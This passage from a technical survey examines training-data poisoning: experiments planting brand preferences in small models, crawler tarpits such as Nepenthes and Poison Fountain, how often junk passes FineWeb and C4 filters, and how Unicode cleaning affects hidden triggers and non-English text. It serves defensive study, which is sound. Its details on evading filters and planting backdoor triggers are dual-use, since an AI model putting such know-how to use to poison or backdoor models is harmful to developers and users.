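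The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser with scripts running. Most ad slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another site, whose contents browsers keep separate from the page. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, all of which turned out to be either topic suggestions generated by Google or stray program code. The study did not cover sponsored articles and other advertisements that a site's owner approves, which could still reach a training set.

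### Preferences before and after post-training

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments change a model by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text. They mixed in short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They then tested the models on new pairs of statements that were identical except that the two company names were swapped. The score is how often the model gave a higher probability to the statement favouring the same company as the planted texts, so an unbiased model scores about 50%.

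The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, compared with a clean model of the same size. The percentages in the headings are the planted text's share of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Post-trained, 0.001% | Post-trained, 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
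| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the smallest dose had a stronger effect on larger models. After post-training on clean example answers, little of the preference remained in the largest model. With only 20 test items for each pair of companies, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance. The planted texts in the table looked like chat transcripts. Texts without speaker labels, which are harder to filter out, changed the pretrained models about as much, but their effect on the largest model disappeared after post-training (−0.3 points).

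Even the smallest dose, 0.001%, would take a large number of comments to plant at the estimated survival rate of 0.13%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so this dose is about 520,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per comment, about 10,000 comments would have to survive, which would take nearly 8 million attempts.

### Feeding junk to crawlers

Some people already try to spoil training data, mostly on their own websites. In January 2025, developers released two programs, Nepenthes and Iocaine, that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. These programs, called tarpits, mainly waste the crawler's time. Nepenthes fills its pages with text from a Markov generator. The generator picks each word based on what followed the preceding words in some sample text, so the phrases sound normal but the text as a whole makes no sense.

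Poison Fountain appeared around the turn of 2026, and its organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Futurism relays one organiser's claim that its members work for major American AI companies, but nobody seems to have confirmed this. Website owners set their servers to pass crawlers' requests to the service, which answers each one with newly generated text or code. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that depends heavily on one developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit group and announced 11 new versions between February and June.

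Poison Fountain's output is readable. The researchers collected 2,000 responses and checked 322 by hand. Of those 322, 68.0% contained at least one error, such as broken logic, a misused programming function or an invented fact. One sports report mentions the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist.

There seems to be no figure for the total amount of text Poison Fountain has served, but another experiment shows how much crawlers will download. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a fictitious company's website with billions of possible pages, each assembled from prewritten pieces. The site answered a billion requests in five months, including about 248 million from Alibaba's crawler, 151 million from OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million from Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The companies may have discarded the pages after downloading them.

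Far less of this material appears in public archives. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 for output from eight addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving junk. They found 14 documents from Poison Fountain, 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit, and none from the other five addresses. Another 4,353 documents came from two sites that no Reddit post had mentioned, both run by Iocaine's developer. All the sites with archived documents belong to the people who built the tools. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in the archives.

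Some volunteers limit which crawlers receive their planted text. By default, the forum add-on *Discourse Poison Fountain* lists its poisoned pages in robots.txt, the file site owners use to mark pages that crawlers should avoid, so only crawlers that ignore the file receive the text.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the junk through copies of the filters used for FineWeb and C4, two public collections of web text.

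| Text | Passes FineWeb's filters | Passes C4's filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poison Fountain, text only | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| English pages from the raw crawl | 33.2% | 46.8% |

A stricter set of filters, from the DCLM collection, kept at most 2% of any of the junk. But the filters responded to a page's form, not its errors. Nearly all the Poison Fountain text they removed failed a rule about how many words must contain a letter. That rule also removes genuine technical documentation. Deleting the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs in the home-made tarpit's page format cut the pass rate under FineWeb's filters from 91.9% to 16.4%.

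Poison Fountain's code did better still, passing the filters for StarCoder2's training data 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary GitHub code. But those filters work on code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to one.

At least one junk page has reached a published training collection. Zhang and colleagues searched two of FineWeb's 2025 crawls, with more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze. Common Crawl had stored 36 Nepenthes pages in those two crawls, so at the 3.0% pass rate for archived Nepenthes pages, about one would be expected to pass.

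### No demonstrated effect through training

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these campaigns changed a model through its training data. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the junk. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that filtering and review make commercial models considerably harder to poison. This is plausible, but outsiders can't measure the effect.

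The successes that campaigners celebrate have come through live search. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search answers stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, traces the false story partly to a Reddit group that invents misinformation for AI systems to repeat. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that one such group had a following of 46,000 in August. The search tool used existing models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, which could have repeated the story from search results without having trained on it.

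How quickly planted text appears in a chatbot's answers can also show whether it arrived through training or web search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, that is far too soon for training to have had an effect, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching the web.

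## What character cleaning removes and what it damages

Only about 0.13% of attempts to plant a comment in a training set get through crawling and filtering. But most filters keep or discard whole pages without changing the characters on them, so developers also clean the characters. They repair wrong encodings, rewrite equivalent characters in one standard form, and delete invisible characters. Each step can damage text that somebody wrote on purpose, especially in languages other than English.

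### Repairing wrong encodings

ftfy is a common choice for repairs. According to Hugging Face's *fineweb 2*, the company applied it to FineWeb2, a web collection covering more than 1,000 languages. NVIDIA's *text cleaning* describes it as the repair module of NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data.

ftfy handles only the most common mix-ups, which keeps mistaken repairs rare. One of its repairs is riskier than the rest. In UTF-8, "à" is C3 A0, which a program that assumes Latin-1 reads as "Ã" and a no-break space. If another program then replaces the no-break space with an ordinary one, ftfy can treat that ordinary space as the lost byte A0 and restore "à". According to the source code that Debian distributes, this could cause false repairs because spaces are so common, so ftfy tries it only when the evidence is strong.

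ftfy can't tell whether an error is deliberate, either. An article explaining that "café" sometimes appears as "cafÃ©" could come out explaining that "café" sometimes appears as "café".

No tool can recover the original letter from the replacement character U+FFFD. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline for speech transcripts in three Kenyan languages. It rejects any Kikuyu transcript that still contains this character after cleaning, because guessing the letter might teach the model a word that nobody said.

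### NFC and NFKC

Unicode often has two ways to write the same character. "é" can be the single code point U+00E9, or an "e" (U+0065) followed by a combining accent (U+0301). NFC, the milder of two common normalisation forms, turns both into U+00E9. *TokSuite* (2025) points out that without this step, a vocabulary can contain two different tokens that both look like "é".

NFKC does the same and also replaces special variants, such as superscripts and joined letters, with standard characters.

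| Text | After NFC | After NFKC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e + combining accent | é | é |
| 10³ | 10³ | 103 |
| H₂O | H₂O | H2O |
| ﬁ (one joined character) | ﬁ | fi (two letters) |

In the second row, a thousand becomes a hundred and three. ftfy used NFKC by default until version 4.0 and now uses NFC, because NFKC lost too much information.

Neither form catches every duplicate spelling. The Khmer word ធ្វើ ("to do") ends in a vowel that a typist can enter as U+17BE or as U+17C1 followed by U+17B8. Unicode doesn't define these as equivalent, so both spellings survive normalisation. *PrahokBART* (Kaing, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) therefore added rules specific to Khmer when training a model to translate and summarise Khmer text.

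Some developers go further than NFKC. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, splits accented letters into letter and accent, then deletes the accents. That would damage Kikuyu text, in which "ĩ" and "ũ" are different vowels from "i" and "u".

Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, avoid this trade-off by using two levels of normalisation on 983,004 scanned volumes from Harvard Library. In the text they publish, they only apply NFC and remove zero-width spaces, so curly quotation marks and joined letters remain. To find duplicate passages, they make a temporary copy with NFKC, plain quotation marks and no line breaks, so two scans of the same page can match even if one has "ﬁ" and the other "fi".

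### Deleting invisible characters

Invisible characters can hide instructions or a backdoor's trigger, and deleting them is cheap. But many of them affect how ordinary text looks.

| Ordinary use | Invisible characters | Effect of deleting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persian "I want" | a zero-width non-joiner between می and خواهم | the two parts run together |
| Marathi letter combinations | joiners and non-joiners | some letters change shape |
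| Khmer and Thai line breaks | zero-width spaces | a line may break inside a word |
| Family emoji | zero-width joiners between the people | separate people |
| Welsh flag | six tag characters | a plain black flag |

Kaing and colleagues delete invisible characters from all their Khmer text. They consider these characters unnecessary for a language model and suggest that a dictionary or special rules could handle the rare cases in which the display depends on them. They delete the characters before applying their spelling rules because a zero-width space between U+17C1 and U+17B8 would prevent the rules from recognizing the pair. Their model, PrahokBART, beat mBART50, a multilingual model with almost three times as many parameters, at translation, summarization and headline generation. PrahokBART also had carefully selected Khmer text and a program that separates words, so this comparison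 doesn't show the effect of the deletions alone.

Lowry-Duda and colleagues delete zero-width spaces from scanned books, which is easier to justify than deleting them from web pages. A printed page contains no zero-width spaces, so the scanning software added any that appear in the text, but the author of a web page may have typed them.

In *L3Cube-MahaPOS*, Ingle, Ghode and colleagues (2026) deleted redundant joiners from a collection of 32,354 Marathi news sentences but kept those that change a letter's appearance. This preserves the spelling but requires rules for each script, which is easier for a collection in one language than for one with hundreds.

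*DeBERTa-ConPara* applies a simpler, broader rule and removes every character that Unicode classifies as a format character, including joiners, zero-width spaces and tag characters. Used alone, this rule would damage Persian text by removing its joiners. It would also miss variation selectors, which belong to a different class and which Glassworm used to hide its code.

### Mathematics and code

Mathematics and code use symbols in ways that are rare in prose, so both character cleaning and page filters can damage them. Some cleaning tools replace every run of spaces with a single space. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line show which loop or function the line belongs to, so the changed code may fail or do something different.

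C4's filters drop every page that contains a curly brace. Java, C and JavaScript use braces to group instructions, and LaTeX, the usual format for typing formulas, also uses them. *Mangosteen* (2025), a Thai web collection, adopted the rule. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) kept only some of C4's rules, and Hugging Face left all of C4's rules out of FineWeb2 because they seemed to make multilingual models worse.

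Filters based on symbol ratios have a similar effect. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes one that drops documents with more than 25% symbols. Not counting spaces, half the characters in the line "for (i = 0; i < n; i++)" are symbols, so the filter would probably drop a page of code alone. It would keep a tutorial with enough prose around its code.

Sometimes the loss is intentional. In *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model*, Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues (2025) removed documents with code or many mathematical symbols from the training text of a Hindi and English model. They wanted a model for ordinary language and thought code and formulas would reduce the variety of language in the text.

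### Character loss in four biomedical databases

Text may have lost characters before a developer receives it. In *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, Czuma (2026) measured this loss in four databases that researchers use to collect medical abstracts. Czuma randomly sampled 4,000 English research articles published in 2024 and held in PubMed Central, an open archive, then downloaded their abstracts from all four databases on 4 June 2026 and checked them for 51 code points chosen in advance.

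The table shows how often an abstract that contained a type of character in the archive still had at least one in the database.

| Characters | PubMed | Crossref | OpenAlex | Semantic Scholar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dashes, minus signs and curly quotation marks | 0.6% | 98.0% | 34.0% | 96.1% |
| Mathematical and scientific symbols | 99.7% | 99.2% | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| Greek letters | 99.3% | 98.2% | 95.5% | 95.2% |
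| Special spaces | 97.8% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 59.6% |

PubMed replaces typographic punctuation with plain keyboard characters. OpenAlex stores an abstract as a list of words and their positions, so it cannot record which kind of space separated them.

Most readers wouldn't notice either change, but both could affect a program's results. A search for doses written with an en dash, such as "300–500 mg", will find almost none in PubMed. Some researchers count em dashes as a sign of AI writing, but em dashes survived in only 1.0% of the PubMed abstracts that had them, compared with 26.9% in OpenAlex and 96.4% in Crossref, so the count depends partly on the database. Combining databases also makes duplicates harder to find, because two copies of an abstract no longer match exactly.

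The actual losses may be larger, since an abstract that kept only one of its ten dashes still counted as preserved. Publishers may also have changed characters before the text reached the archive. Czuma did not test whether these changes affect language models. Missing abstracts may be a bigger problem for someone building a training collection, since Crossref had none for about a quarter of the articles, including all 360 from the publisher Elsevier.

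### Dropping whole documents

Page filters remove far more text than character cleaning does. *KORMo* (2025), a paper on a Korean model, describes the usual rules, which remove a document if it has too many symbols for its number of words, too few letters and digits, or too many lines that begin with a bullet. These rules are meant to catch spam, page templates and broken tables.

The share that a rule removes depends on how the rule is defined and which filters run before it. *Olmo 3* reports that the symbol filters in Dolma 3 removed 22.1% of the original documents. In the Blu-WERP pipeline, the limit on symbols per word removed 0.02%.

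Dolma 3's filters for length, symbols and repetition must have removed most non-English pages before its language filter ran. The language filter removed only 2.44% of the documents, whereas FineWeb2 found that about 60% of Common Crawl documents failed the same 0.65 threshold for English. Losing those pages does no harm in Dolma 3, because its web text is meant to be English. But a developer who copied the filters for another language and left out only the English check would still lose much of the text.

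### The cost to smaller languages

In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) measured how text filters affect models in nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. They trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether a filter had been applied to their training text, and compared the scores.

A language classifier gives each document a confidence score, and developers often use the same minimum for every language. Penedo and colleagues found that Arabic and Russian did best with a minimum above 0.8, and Swahili with about 0.3. They therefore set it separately for each language:

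minimum = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − σ))

Here the median is the middle score for documents in that language, and σ is the standard deviation of those scores. For a language with a median of 0.55 and a σ of 0.2, the minimum is 0.35. mC4's minimum of 0.7, which it uses for every language, would discard more than half of that language's documents.

Removing a large share of the documents can improve a model. The Swahili model improved most with a minimum that removed almost 65% of them. Many pages that a classifier assigns to a small language are in a larger, related one, and these sometimes make up more than 90% of the small language's collection. Lowering the minimum to recover lost text can therefore add text in the wrong language.

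Rules designed for English cause other problems. Penedo and colleagues require each document to contain at least two very common words. For some languages, the automatically generated lists of these words included many English ones because the source text, particularly Wikipedia, contained so much English. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) drops the requirement for closing punctuation in Arabic because informal web pages often omit it. *Mangosteen* reports that three language classifiers all failed on Thai, so it instead keeps documents in which at least half the characters are Thai.

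Even a filter made for one language can be biased. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scores a page by how many of its five-character sequences also occur in a Wikipedia sample. News with many Somali names gets a low score, although a Somali model may need exactly those names. No one has yet trained a model on the collection to measure the effect.

Adapting the rules helped in FineWeb2. Models trained on it beat those trained on earlier multilingual collections in 11 of 14 languages, though collections built by hand for one language sometimes did better. But good filters can't supply missing text, and for 70% of the 1,868 language-script combinations in FineWeb2, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

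### What current collections do

| Source | Text | Changes within a document | Which documents stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | English web pages | hides email and public IP addresses | English score of at least 0.65, some C4 rules, its own filters |
| Penedo and colleagues | web pages in over 1,000 languages | ftfy, hides email and IP addresses | limits set for each language, no C4 rules |
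| *Olmo 3* | English web pages in Dolma 3 | deletes lines with too many digits or stock phrases such as "items in cart" | limits on length, symbols and repetition, English score of at least 0.65 |
| Pundalik and colleagues | English and Hindi | ftfy, hides personal details | high quality scores, no code or formulas |
| Lowry-Duda and colleagues | scanned books in about 250 languages | NFC, deletes zero-width spaces, page numbers and running headers | all but one volume, with labels for language and duplicates |

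Many developers inherit these choices. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on about 450 billion tokens from four published sources, including FineWeb's educational pages. Its developers relied mainly on the filters already applied to those sources. If an earlier filter wrongly removed a kind of text, a later developer can't restore it from the filtered copy.

### A filter that catches 99% of planted documents

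Suppose a collection of a billion documents includes 1,000 planted ones. A filter catches 99% of the planted documents and wrongly removes 1% of the rest.

| | Planted | Good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed | 990 | 9,999,990 |
| Kept | 10 | 989,999,010 |

Only about one in 10,000 of the removed documents was planted. Checking the removed documents for mistakes would take one person 19 years at one document a minute, without breaks. For even half of the removals to be correct, the filter could wrongly remove only about one good document in a million.

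Deleting everything might still be worthwhile. Ten planted documents are far fewer than the 250 that installed the gibberish backdoor, and losing 1% of the good text is minor compared with the 85% that Dolma 3's filters discard. But treating the 1% as minor assumes the mistakes are spread evenly. If two million of them are in a language with 2.5 million documents, that language loses 80% of its text. The 99% also applies only to planted documents like those used to test the filter.

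### Alternatives to deletion

Developers have several other ways to deal with a suspicious string.

| Response | Hazard it addresses | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the document | poisoned documents and pages of spam | loses good text around the string |
| Strip the characters | hidden instructions and invisible triggers | damages joiners and flags, erases owners' marks |
| Replace them with a visible marker | the same, but leaves a sign that something was there | loses the original characters |
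| Exclude the span from the training loss | learning to reproduce random strings | someone must find the span first |
| Keep it and monitor the model | problems that filters miss | the string can still affect the model |

Stripping or replacing odd characters does nothing against a trigger such as an ordinary file path.

**Visible markers** are already common for damaged text. Some software stores an emoji as two halves, and ftfy puts a replacement character where one half is missing. Ingle and colleagues replaced some web addresses and numbers with placeholders. Replacing every run of invisible characters with the same marker might also weaken an invisible trigger, because the marker would also appear on harmless pages, followed by normal text. Nobody seems to have tested this.

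**Excluding a span from the loss** means that the model reads the span but gets no training in predicting it. Each token receives a weight m, which is 0 inside the span and 1 elsewhere:

loss = −(m₁ log p₁ + … + mₙ log pₙ) / (m₁ + … + mₙ)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two ordinary words and 1/1,000 to the random token that follows. The average loss over all three is about 3.2, and most of it comes from the random token. Without that token, the average loss is about 1.4.

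Excluding a span from the training loss can stop a backdoor only if the span covers the response. If it covers only the trigger, the model still learns to produce the response that follows. The method could also create a new kind of glitch token, which the model might learn to read but not to write, because a token that occurs only in excluded spans is never a training target. Developers often use this method in post-training so that a model learns to write the assistant's replies and not the user's messages. No published experiment seems to have tried it on unreadable strings in pretraining.

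A developer can keep text without training on all of it. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) describes 1.4 billion pairs of search queries and documents, each stored with labels for quality and duplication. Filtering happens only when training starts and leaves 665 million pairs, so another developer can choose different limits without repeating the work. Penedo and colleagues similarly published a version of FineWeb2 from before quality filtering. A developer who does train on suspicious text can monitor the finished model by scanning it for backdoors and checking an agent's commands before they run.

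### Cleaning the tokenizer's text and the model's text

The tokenizer and the model need training text that has been cleaned in the same way. Suppose a developer trains a tokenizer on raw web pages, where it learns a token for "e" followed by a combining accent, and then applies NFC to the text before training the model. The token never occurs in the model's training text, so it stays untrained, like "xqz" in the toy example. It will appear when a user pastes text with separate accents, unless the developer also applies NFC to users' input.

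A developer can create the same gap by removing a whole subject from the training text. Pundalik and colleagues used program code and formulas to design a tokenizer, but removed both from PARAM-1's training text. They eventually trained PARAM-1 with the existing Nemotron tokenizer instead. If that tokenizer's vocabulary also has entries for pieces of code, some of them may have appeared rarely or never in the training text.

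Text prepared for one model can also be wrong for another. Kaing and colleagues scored their translations with COMET, a separate model with its own tokenizer. Their Khmer preprocessing didn't suit that tokenizer, so they skipped that step when scoring.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* trains its detector on raw text and cleans only the text that the finished detector receives. Some training passages were disguised with lookalike letters and invisible characters, and cleaning them had removed the examples from which the detector could learn to recognise the disguises. Developers of language models may face a similar choice. Claude Opus 5 warned a user about an invisible instruction, which a model might not learn to do if its training text contained no invisible characters. A developer could strip these characters from the web text and add a small set of labelled examples in post-training, provided that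 the model's vocabulary can still represent the characters.
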